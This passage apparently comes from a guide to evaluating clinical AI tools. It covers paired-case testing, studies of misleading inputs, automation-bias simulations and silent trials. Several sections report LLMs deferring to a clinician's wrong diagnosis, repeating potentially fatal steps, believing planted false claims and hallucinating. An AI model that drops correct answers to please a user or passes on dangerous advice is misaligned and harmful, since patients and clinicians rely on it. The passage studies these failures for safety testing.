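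This reply shows that format matters, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the researchers couldn't access it. LLMs wrote the researchers' cases and judged the free-text answers. The abstract says every model recognised ketoacidosis every time, but this was true only of the researchers' own cases. On the original study's prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in 9 of 16 versions of the ketoacidosis case and 7 of 16 versions of the asthma case, while GPT-5.2 did so in all 32.

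A hospital should test the tool in the format its staff or patients will use. If the live tool answers in free text and can ask questions, the test should allow both.

### A worked example with 60 pairs

Suppose the practice writes 60 different plain cases and adds a misleading earlier diagnosis to a copy of each. The tool is unsafe on 3 of the plain versions and 12 of the changed ones.

| | Changed version safe | Changed version unsafe |
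|---|---|---|
| Plain version safe | 47 | 10 |
| Plain version unsafe | 1 | 2 |

The unsafe rate rises from 5% to 20%. McNemar's exact test asks whether chance could explain the difference, using only the 11 pairs in which the two versions had different results. If the misleading diagnosis had no effect, each of these pairs would be as likely to improve as to worsen, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 1, in either direction, is

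*p* = 2 × (1 + 11)/2¹¹ = 24/2,048 ≈ 0.012

In the calculation, 1 is the number of ways that none of the 11 pairs could improve, and 11 is the number of ways that exactly one could. If the misleading diagnosis had no effect, a result at least this uneven would occur only about 1.2% of the time, so the misleading diagnosis probably makes the tool less safe. The rise of 15 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 25 points.

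The team chose the test cases for their difficulty, so the practice has to estimate from its own records how often the problem will occur in real consultations. If its region has 100,000 consultations a year and 1 in 500 involves a misleading earlier diagnosis, that makes 200 consultations. A 20% unsafe rate would produce 40 unsafe answers, compared with 10 at the plain rate of 5%. If 1 in 20 consultations involves a misleading diagnosis, the totals rise to 1,000 and 250 unsafe answers. Both estimates assume that the real cases are as hard as the written ones.

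The calculation also assumes 60 separate cases. Ten variants of each of six cases would give the same number of pairs but much less evidence, since one badly handled case could produce ten failures.

McNemar's test ignores severity too. If three pairs worsened and none improved, *p* would be 0.25, which most researchers would consider not significant. But if one of those three patients had a ruptured aneurysm and the tool told them to stay at home, the team should still act on that error.

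### Misleading suggestions from clinicians

Clinicians often tell a tool what they think before asking for its opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how much this affects the answer. They gave 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to 21 versions of eight models, some differing only in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each version received every case 20 times without a list, 20 times with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, and 20 times with a misleading list.

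The misleading list left out the correct diagnosis and replaced the expert's next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. A medical student drafted these steps and a clinician checked them. The prompt told the models to do their own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

The misleading list lowered the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 5.4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 versions. GPT-4o's share fell the most, by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed. The expert's list raised the share by 20.4 points, but it contained the correct diagnosis, so some models may have copied it.

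Clinicians rated how much harm each misleading step could do. On average, the models repeated 32% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 runs, but only 5% in more than half of the runs. A team that ran each case once would therefore miss many of these failures. The percentages are rough because they appear to be based on only 27 potentially fatal steps.

In the same study, a simulated clinician also argued with the models. When GPT-4o had the right diagnosis and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, it switched to the wrong one 97% of the time. The GPT-5 versions that reasoned at length switched only 6% to 7% of the time. But when they were wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, they switched only about 27% of the time. A model that rarely changes its answer would score well on a test made up entirely of misleading suggestions, so some pairs should include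 a correct suggestion.

The misleading list both omitted the diagnosis and included bad next steps, so the study can't show which change made the models' answers worse. The remedies are easy to apply, though. Adding a statement that the clinician wasn't confident largely recovered the lost diagnoses in the three models tested. Staff can also ask for the tool's opinion before giving their own, which Lopez and colleagues recommend for models that tend to agree with the user.

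### False statements presented as fact

Zhou and colleagues used a much larger set of 10,932 multiple-choice questions. They tested 11 model versions on each question as written, then again after adding one false sentence that supported a wrong answer. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%.

The false claim made 69.5% of previously correct answers wrong when it appeared to come from an authority, such as a guideline or discharge note, compared with 18.5% when it appeared to come from the patient. A hospital should therefore test its tool with false statements in the kinds of documents the tool reads, such as an old discharge letter with the wrong diagnosis.

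To find out how harmful the wrong answers could be, the researchers sampled 100 English-language tasks for a panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and researchers to review. They balanced the tasks by source of the false claim and used answers from three strong models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6). By the time of the analysis, the panel had finished 89 tasks and classed 34 of them (38.2%) as worst-case outputs, meaning the answer was wrong, relied on the false claim and could cause serious harm.

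The 38.2% probably overstates the rate of dangerous answers, even on this benchmark. The paper describes the sample as random, but at least 75 of the 89 answers (84%) were wrong. Based on the same three models' scores on the full benchmark, about 60% should have been wrong. The 11 unfinished tasks are too few to explain the gap, so the sample probably contained too many failures. The 38.2% also uses the more cautious rating wherever two reviewers disagreed. Counting only answers that both reviewers rated worst-case lowers the figure to 20.2%.

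Even 20% would be alarming in a clinic, but questions there wouldn't all contain a false sentence. The models were also much more accurate when given a sentence supporting each possible answer, including a true one for the correct answer. Their average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no added sentences.

### Safety and accuracy on radiology questions

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes SaFE-Scale, a project in which 34 models run on local computers answered 200 text-only radiology questions. A radiologist had already labelled the answer options that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, and choosing one of them counted as a high-risk error. The error also counted as overconfident if the model gave much the same answer each time the question was repeated.

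Each model answered every question under six conditions.

| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Overconfident dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Evidence written by a clinician who knew the answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same evidence plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Passages from a radiology website | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
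| A report from a multi-step search of that website | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as the model could take | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

Wind and colleagues conclude that safety did not consistently improve with accuracy. In their best example, multi-step search was more accurate than simple search but produced more high-risk errors and more overconfident errors, so a hospital choosing between the two on accuracy would have picked the more dangerous option.

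However, the table supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. The clinician's evidence greatly improved accuracy and safety, and between 40% and 47% of wrong answers were high-risk in every condition. Large gains in accuracy made the models safer, but small gains did not reliably indicate better safety.

The distracting sentence had a similar relative effect on both measures. High-risk errors rose by about a third, and wrong answers of all kinds rose by about a quarter, from 5.9% to 7.5%. The second increase looks much smaller when it is reported as a 1.6-point fall in accuracy.

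The labels are also uncertain. A second radiologist agreed with the first on only 59.8% of the options when judging which were high-risk, so the absolute rates could change a lot with a different reviewer.

The errors were concentrated in a few questions. On 15 of the 200 questions, more than half of the 34 models made high-risk errors when given only the question, and on one of them 33 models did. A hospital that finds cases like these should keep them and test every new version of its tool on them.

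### What newer models show

SaFE-Scale tested models that anyone can download, such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, but not GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. The other two studies tested versions of these commercial models that their makers have since replaced.

Newer models often resist misleading input better than older ones, but not reliably. In the study by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Pro was the most resistant model. But its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was one of the most easily misled models in the study by Zhou and colleagues. With reasoning set to high, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 65% of its correct answers to wrong ones after one false sentence. The two studies used different kinds of misleading input, so a model that passes one test may fail the other.

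More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. It made GPT-5.4 slightly harder to mislead, but for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share of correct answers that became wrong rose from 37.5% to 54.0%.

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested four later models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. The researchers gave each model 300 altered medical questions under both a standard prompt and a prompt about whether the evidence was sufficient, then compared the answers. The gain in safety from the second prompt depended on who or what judged the answers, and the loss in helpfulness varied by model. A hospital should rerun its own pairs after each update rather than assume that a vendor's new model or safety prompt has solved the problem.

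### Are written cases too tidy?

The main criticism of written cases is that they are tidier than real patients. Whoever writes a case has already picked out the facts that matter, which is much of the work of diagnosis.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI triaging patients with little or no help from a clinician wouldn't necessarily do better with more medical knowledge, because the patient may never mention the crucial fact. It cites a study of 1,298 members of the public and three older LLMs. The models identified the relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given written scenarios, but the figure fell below 34.5% when people described the problem in a conversation.

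In the ChatGPT Health dispute, Ramaswamy and colleagues think real patients would fare even worse than the results suggest, because patients leave things out. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a real conversation also lets the tool ask questions, so patients could fare better or worse. The evidence on whether asking questions helps is mixed. Sivanathan and colleagues cite one study in which prompting a model to ask for more history lowered its accuracy by as much as 11.3%. In another study, with 13,917 people, a systematic interview about symptoms worked better than letting the user lead.

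The best argument for written cases is that evaluators can test rare dangers only by deliberately including them in test cases. If a condition appears in one in 5,000 consultations, a practice with 20,000 consultations a year would see it about four times a year and need about 15 years to collect 60 cases. It would also be unethical to enter a false diagnosis in a real patient's record to see what the tool does.

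Sivanathan and colleagues don't dispute this, and some of their own evidence comes from 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When they cut the history to 20% of the full information, the rate at which models flagged that it was too early to decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. They call for more simulated patients, with facts deliberately withheld. They also want proof that the simulations are realistic: clinicians shouldn't be able to tell them from real transcripts, rare conditions should appear as often as they do in real life, and the results should predict how the tool performs on real patients.

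A single practice can't check all of that, but it can make its cases less tidy by basing them on past incidents and keeping the patients' own vague wording. A colleague can also play the patient and reveal some facts only if the tool asks. In the aneurysm case, the man might complain of back pain and not mention that he fainted. If the tool suggests painkillers without asking about fainting, the practice has found a danger that a test using the full written history would have missed.

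## Watching clinicians use the tool in simulation

In a simulation, clinicians use the tool on invented patients while the team watches what they do with its answers. Written cases show what makes a tool give an unsafe answer, but not whether a clinician would spot the mistake or abandon a correct diagnosis because the tool suggested a different one. Because the patients are invented, nobody comes to harm if a clinician follows bad advice.

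The team has to test the tool with each group of clinicians who will use it, because it can help one group and not another. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), LLM suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists.

The setting matters too, so this work belongs to human factors, the study of how people, tools, tasks and surroundings together make work safe or unsafe. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies and sorted what helped or hindered implementation into 37 themes. Twenty themes appeared as both a help and a hindrance. The studies often focused on the tool's performance and included little about clinicians' experience.

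### Running a usability test

To design a usability test, the team picks the hazards in the hazard log that depend on what a user does and turns each into a task. In the outpatient example, one hazard was that a hurried doctor would enter "no known allergies" to get past the compulsory allergy field. The task might be to see a patient, played by a colleague, and sign the note before the next patient arrives in ten minutes. The instructions shouldn't mention allergies, because a doctor who knows what the test is about will be careful.

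Participants should resemble the people who will use the tool. For the scribe, that means specialist nurses as well as doctors, including someone who joined last week and someone who dislikes the software. Everyone works in a training copy of the record system, with the same screens and interruptions as in the clinic.

Participants think aloud while they work. A nurse who says "it's gone green, so it must have checked the allergies" reveals a misunderstanding that an observer couldn't have seen from her clicks. One person runs the session while an observer records use errors. A use error is an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a result the manufacturer didn't intend or the user didn't expect. The observer also records near misses, such as when a doctor enters "no known allergies", stops, and goes back to ask the patient. Neither the observer nor the person running the session helps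 unless the participant is completely stuck.

Interviews come last so that the questions don't give away what the team is looking for. Suppose two of eight clinicians enter "no known allergies" without asking the patient, and a third nearly does. All three say they thought the scribe would add any allergies mentioned during the visit. The team could add a "not asked" option and a note that the scribe doesn't fill in this field, then repeat the test with new clinicians.

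Participants can explain what confused them, but they may not know whether the tool made their answers worse. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 medical students ranked diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy didn't change, so a student's rating didn't show whether the AI had helped or hurt.

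### Early tests and final tests

The allergy test is a formative test, used to find problems while the team can still fix them. Five to eight people are often enough, and the team can change the design between sessions. A summative test is used to judge whether the finished design is safe enough to use. The team decides beforehand which use errors would be unacceptable and doesn't change the design during the test.

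Under the international standard IEC 62366-1, manufacturers of medical devices should describe the intended users and setting and list the use errors that could cause harm. They should then test the interface during development, and test the final version in the scenarios where a mistake could hurt someone. The standard doesn't specify how many participants the tests need.

For the final test, the FDA's 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, concentrates on critical tasks, meaning those that could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or not at all. It calls for at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, working with the finished product in realistic conditions. It rules out asking participants to think aloud at this stage, because people don't do that in real work. The guidance sets no pass mark, but the manufacturer has to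 find out why each serious use error happened and consider whether a better design would prevent it.

Fifteen people are enough to find common problems but not rare ones. If a design confuses one user in ten, a test with 15 users has a 79% chance of showing the problem at least once. If all 15 complete a task safely, the true error rate could still be as high as 20%, according to the rule of three.

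Hospitals can ask a vendor for the report of its summative test. Makers of AI scribes that don't count as medical devices may not have one, in which case the hospital's own test could be the first. Vendors who do have a report should expect to be asked whether any of the tool's outputs in the test were wrong. Neither document was written with LLM advice in mind, and a product could pass a test in which every user understood the screen and the advice was always right.

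### Planting wrong advice

To measure automation bias, the team mixes wrong advice with right advice and compares clinicians' decisions with those they make unaided. The errors have to be ones the tool could plausibly make, so the best source is output review or the difficult test cases. Other clinicians should confirm beforehand which advice is wrong. The set should also include silent failures, such as when a patient has a collapsed lung but the tool marks nothing on the X-ray.

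Evaluators can get the unaided decisions in two ways. In one, half the clinicians see a case with advice and half see it without. In the other, each clinician decides, sees the advice and then decides again. The second method needs fewer people, but it may underestimate the bias. Karraz and Shahin cite an experiment in which people relied less on the AI when they had to commit to their own judgement first. If the live tool shows its advice immediately, the test should too.

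The team must also choose how often the advice is wrong. If half of it is wrong, participants will soon stop trusting the tool. If only one recommendation in 50 is wrong, each person may have to work through 50 cases to see one error. Most experimenters compromise by making between a quarter and a half of the advice wrong, and some start with a few correct answers to build trust. At the end, the team has to tell participants which advice was wrong, so that nobody follows it when treating real patients.

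### A worked example with 20 doctors

Suppose an emergency department tests a tool that advises whether patients with chest pain can go home. Twenty doctors each decide the same 24 cases, 12 with the tool's advice and 12 without. The advice is right for 18 cases and wrong for six, and these are split evenly between each doctor's two sets. Ten doctors see each case with the advice and ten see it without.

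| | With advice | Without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions in cases where the advice was wrong | 24 of 60 (40%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Wrong decisions in cases where the advice was right | 18 of 180 (10%) | 36 of 180 (20%) |

The doctors accepted the advice in 40% of the cases where it was wrong. They would have made the same mistake in 20% of the wrong-advice cases without it, so the advice raised the rate of these mistakes by 20 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for that increase is roughly 4 to 36 points, and probably wider because each doctor made three of the decisions. When the advice was right, the doctors rejected it 10% of the time, but seeing it still halved their error rate.

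Vendors and hospitals often report the override rate, the share of recommendations that clinicians reject. Here the doctors rejected 36 wrong recommendations and 18 right ones, which is 54 of 240, or 22.5%. Suppose that doctors at a second hospital also reject 54, but nine are wrong and 45 are right. The override rate is again 22.5%, yet these doctors accept 85% of the wrong advice and reject 25% of the right advice. They make 96 wrong decisions, compared with 42 at the first hospital.

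Whether the tool helps overall depends on how often it is wrong. If *w* is the share of wrong advice, the first hospital's error rate with the tool is

0.4*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*)

This equals the unaided rate of 20% when *w* is one third. If the live tool is wrong 5% of the time, the error rate with it would be 11.5%. That estimate assumes the doctors would distrust the live tool as much as one that is wrong a quarter of the time, which they probably wouldn't. The calculation also counts an unnecessary admission the same as sending home someone having a heart attack, so the team should report the two separately.

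### Experiments with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest effects. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%.

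Intensive care doctors did better in a more realistic setting. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 of them in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, before and after seeing advice the researchers had invented. For two patients, the advice was to give a dangerously high or low dose. The companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, reports that when the researchers piloted the cases on other doctors, 93% of those doctors' judgements about which advice was safe matched the researchers' own.

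The doctors were then asked to imagine that a machine was about to give the recommended dose automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, or about 47% overall.

The paper's abstract gives a more flattering 92% for unsafe advice because it also counts doctors who asked for senior help. It compares this with 29% for safe advice, a figure that excludes such requests. Doctors asked for help 40% of the time before they had seen any advice, so many of the requests may have been unrelated to spotting an error. The researchers acknowledge that the extreme doses may also have made the unsafe advice easier to catch. Each doctor had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse tried to change the doctor's mind. The nurse persuaded two doctors, both junior, to accept unsafe advice.

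*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

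That difference is an average over all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three without errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger. Because the comparison group had correct advice rather than none, the trial can't separate the harm done by the errors from the loss of the help that correct advice would have given.

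In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by an LLM. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them. None of its mistakes were planted. When its suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% of the time if not. Measuring only the aided consultations would therefore have overstated automation bias.

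The remaining 17 points could be due to chance. The assistant also helped, since the doctor's top three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% of those without. One of the three authors works for the assistant's maker.

Clinicians may find natural errors easier to spot than planted ones. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, Google's medical LLM. According to the paper, cardiologists usually identify such errors, many of which they described as mild. However, the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any hallucinations they missed.

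### Training, explanations and warnings

All 44 doctors in the 2025 trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. The course didn't make them immune to wrong advice. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained doctors to compare them with.

The same group has since tested whether a warning helps. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it wrong. As a warning, some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each recommendation, they saw a traffic light and a score averaged from three LLMs of different families. The doctors who saw the warning scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

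The result is promising, but the trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could be responsible. The light also works only when the other LLMs detect the error, and they may be less likely to detect one they would also make than one a researcher has inserted.

The evidence that explanations help is weaker. Festor and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 19 of the doctors in their study and found that they looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe. The doctors didn't look more at the explanations, or go back to the patient's chart to work out what was wrong.

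In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those with no AI. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors, but their figures suggest otherwise. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time, compared with 25.0% to 30.6% for those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The step-by-step answers were also correct more often, in 80% of cases compared with 75%, which may account for some of the gain.

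A third group saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. When the top diagnosis was wrong, these radiologists chose it 63% to 80% of the time. This is surprising because a list of alternatives should encourage doubt. However, the list's top answer was wrong in only seven cases, and the step-by-step answer was wrong in only four, so another set of cases could give a different result.

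Making advice quicker to check may work better than explaining it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which users deferred to the AI more as its output became harder to verify. Clinicians could also be asked to record their own opinion before seeing the tool's. Karraz and Shahin argue that this can't protect against silent failures, because there is no recommendation to respond to. That is true if radiologists record an opinion only on the scans the tool flags, but not if they read every scan before the tool's result appears. Reading every scan first takes more time.

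### A simulated emergency with an AI adviser

A tool can also cause harm by taking up clinicians' attention. In *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm*, Monzani, Barra and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot during the simulated treatment of a child with diabetic ketoacidosis. They say in their subtitle that AI isn't ready to lead such care, but in the simulation the chatbot only gave advice. Twelve specialists in childhood diabetes each led a team through the same scenario. The chatbot was based on GPT-4, had the latest guidelines and could do calculations.

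The specialists rated the chatbot on a scale from −3 to +3, giving it +1.4 for novelty, but −1.05 for clarity, −1.2 for efficiency and −1.1 for dependability. The researchers also watched the teams and interviewed the specialists afterwards, and they report that the chatbot increased the mental workload. Somebody had to give it precise, up-to-date data, and the team then had to pick out the useful parts of its long answers and check them at the busiest moments. The chatbot could provide information from the guidelines, but it couldn't determine whether a surprising potassium result was real or came from a damaged blood sample.

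The evidence for a heavier workload is limited. No team treated the child without the chatbot, and the paper gives no workload scores, so the claim of an increase rests on the impressions of the specialists and observers. The paper also doesn't report treatment errors or delays. A stronger design would have each team treat two similar children, one with the chatbot and one without, in random order. After each case, everyone could fill in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration.

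One scenario and one chatbot can't support broad conclusions. The specialists had all worked on Italy's guidelines for this condition, so they had little to gain from a tool that repeated guidelines. A junior doctor alone at night might find it useful, or might trust it too much. A newer tool that took its data directly from the monitors would remove some of the work. The simulation is mainly useful for showing designers what to fix, which makes it a formative test.

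### When Kenyan clinicians used or ignored advice

A simulation can't show whether clinicians would choose to open the tool in ordinary work, because participants know they are there to use it. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) examined that choice for the LLM tool at Penda Health's Kenyan clinics, using records of 258,106 visits over eight months in 2024 and the views of 42 staff. Clinicians used the tool in 21.7% of the visits, and its monthly use rose from 4% to 47%.

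Clinicians tended to skip the tool when a case looked familiar and open it when a case was complex or unclear. Some used it to confirm what they had already decided. The researchers attribute some of the visits where clinicians skipped the tool to overconfidence, which is plausible, but they didn't measure whether those patients received worse care.

Clinicians also ignored advice that didn't fit local practice. The tool sometimes suggested medicines that weren't available in Kenya, tests that the clinics didn't usually do, or treatment that differed from the national protocol. Four staff said it had misidentified medicines, and one gave the example of a cough syrup it mistook for an antibiotic. The system's logs didn't record whether clinicians followed the advice, so the study couldn't measure how often they rejected it or how often they were right to. A later trial examined adherence.

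Clinicians' trust in the tool grew over the eight months. Several had feared at first that it would replace them, but training and support from colleagues helped change their minds. More trust improves safety only if the tool is reliable. Clinicians rated 31% of the tool's responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs up. Yet in Agweyu and colleagues' review, 7.8% of the tool's most detailed advice was potentially harmful. The two samples differ, but thumbs-up ratings don't measure safety.

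These findings can make a simulation more realistic. Some cases should look routine but contain a hidden danger. Participants should be free not to open the tool, and if they do open it, they should see the version that people use in practice. The Kenyan clinicians asked for a short summary in 61% of their requests and for the most detailed advice in only 15%, so a test of the detailed version would have shown little about everyday use.

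### How simulation differs from real work

People behave differently when they know someone is watching. A doctor wearing eye-tracking glasses in a mock ward will probably check advice more carefully than she would alone at four in the morning, which makes the tool look safer than it is. Participants who suspect a trick may also reject good advice. Others may take less care than usual because no patient will suffer if they are wrong. Many simulations also remove ordinary safeguards, such as phoning a colleague or ordering another test. The team can't correct for all this with a single adjustment, because some of these effects make the tool look safer than it is and others make it look less safe.

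Clinicians are usually under less time pressure in a simulation than in real work. Festor and colleagues set no time limit. The 2025 trial in Pakistan allowed 75 minutes for six written cases, or more than 12 minutes each, with no other patients waiting. Cusacovich and colleagues told their doctors to work from home in a quiet room. A hospital can make the pressure more realistic by running the test on the ward during a normal shift, with phone calls and a second patient who arrives before the first note is finished, although participants will still know that they can stop.

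A simulation session of an hour or two can't show whether clinicians will stop checking the tool's advice after months of finding it good, or whether they will lose skill after long use. The percentages from a simulation are therefore unlikely to hold exactly in the clinic, but comparisons between designs should be more reliable. If doctors accept 40% of wrong advice on one version of a screen and 20% on another under the same conditions, the hospital has a good reason to choose the second.

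## Running the tool silently alongside care

In a silent trial, the team runs the tool on current patients, hides its outputs from the staff treating them, and later compares the outputs with what was wrong with each patient. This tests the tool on the hospital's own patients and data, which a simulation can't do, and its mistakes can't mislead anyone. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) list "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as other names for a silent trial.

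Silent trials suit tools that run automatically, such as risk scores and image readers. An LLM that responds only when a clinician asks for advice produces no output in a silent trial unless the team submits the requests.

### From a fixed version to a decision

The team starts by choosing a software version and an alert threshold to keep throughout the trial. If the vendor updates the model halfway through, the results will mix data from two versions of the tool. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe software for running silent trials in pathology departments. It stores the model's name and version with every result. If the vendor hosts the model, the hospital should get a written agreement that the vendor won't change it during the trial.

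The tool has to receive its data by the same route and at the same moment as it would in real use. An overnight database export isn't good enough, because by then late blood results have arrived and somebody may have corrected errors.

The outputs go to a file that the treating staff can't open, because staff who see them may act on them and distort the results. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model at four US health systems where staff could already see its alerts. The study's definition of sepsis depended partly on whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could make a false alarm count as a correct prediction. Sepsis rates didn't change after the hospitals switched versions, which suggests the effect was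 small. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

Clinicians who haven't seen the outputs then decide which patients had the condition. As in output review, they have to look for missed cases as well as check the alerts. If four of 886 patients without an alert have sepsis, a random sample of 100 will probably include none of them. The team can instead search for patients who died, moved to intensive care or started antibiotics, and have clinicians review their records. It can then use a random sample to check that the search works.

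Finally, the team compares the results with criteria it wrote down before the trial. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a week might get these results after six weeks, during which 120 patients had sepsis:

| Measure | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions that received a score | At least 98% | 93% |
| Scores ready within 15 minutes of new data | At least 95% | 97% |
| Sensitivity, counting patients without a score as missed | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval at least 70% | 80% (73% to 87%) |
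| Alerts per week | No more than 120 | 114 |

The tool has failed on one measure, so the hospital doesn't switch it on. If most of the patients without a score came from another hospital whose blood results arrive in a separate system, the technical staff can connect that system and repeat the trial. Without the written criterion, people who had spent six weeks on the project might well have decided that 93% was close enough. A six-week trial in summer also can't show how well the tool will work during the winter flu season.

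### Faults that old data hide

Old records are usually complete by the time anyone tests a tool on them, but live records have gaps. Morrison, Overley and colleagues (2026), in *Development to implementation to evaluation*, describe a tool at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta that sorts patients with suspected infection into four groups by their vital signs. Its purpose is to identify one group, with low blood pressure, that may do better with a particular type of intravenous fluid. The team ran the tool silently and recalculated 25 patients' groups by hand. In four cases the record system had replaced a missing vital sign with a zero, so a missing blood pressure could have looked like a dangerously low one.

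The team changed the rules so that the tool would not assess patients with missing vital signs, and it assessed the next 25 cases correctly. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as 12%. Under the new rule, some patients get no assessment, so a hospital that makes a similar change should count them.

How evaluators count patients without a score can greatly change a tool's results. Wong and colleagues tested a sepsis model whose scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so they excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. They set the alert threshold so that the model found 60% of the remaining cases. If the excluded patients are counted as missed, the model found only about 42% of all cases.

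A tool can also perform well in testing but be useless in practice because its alerts come too late. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) warns that a model may depend on information that exists only because a doctor was already suspicious and ordered tests. If a sepsis score rises mainly because someone ordered a lactate test, staff already suspect the problem by the time they see the alert. The team should therefore record when staff first acted on their own suspicion and compare that with the time of the alert.

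Problems with the data feed may affect a model's performance more than changes in the patients do. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, 2021) followed a model that predicts infections caught in hospital through 26,864 live hospital stays. The model did slightly worse than on the previous year's records, mainly because the data reached it differently and less because of changes in patients and clinical practice, even though the live year fell during the COVID-19 pandemic.

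### The kidney tool that flagged everyone

The Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto found a similar fault in a tool for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Some cases clear up and others need surgery. The tool was meant to use ultrasound images to tell these cases apart and spare some infants invasive tests. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe in *The silent trial* what happened when they tried it on new patients.

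They measured performance mainly by AUROC, which is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. A perfect tool scores 1, and a coin toss scores 0.5. The tool scored 0.90 on old images but only 0.50 in the silent trial, when a separate research team ran it on 523 kidneys from August to December 2020. Its sensitivity of 100% would have been misleading on its own, because the tool flagged every kidney and so had a specificity, the share of healthy cases it correctly leaves alone, of 0%.

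The researchers first suspected a change in the patients. The children in the silent trial were younger (35 weeks old on average, compared with 61), and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right (42%, compared with 36%). But giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

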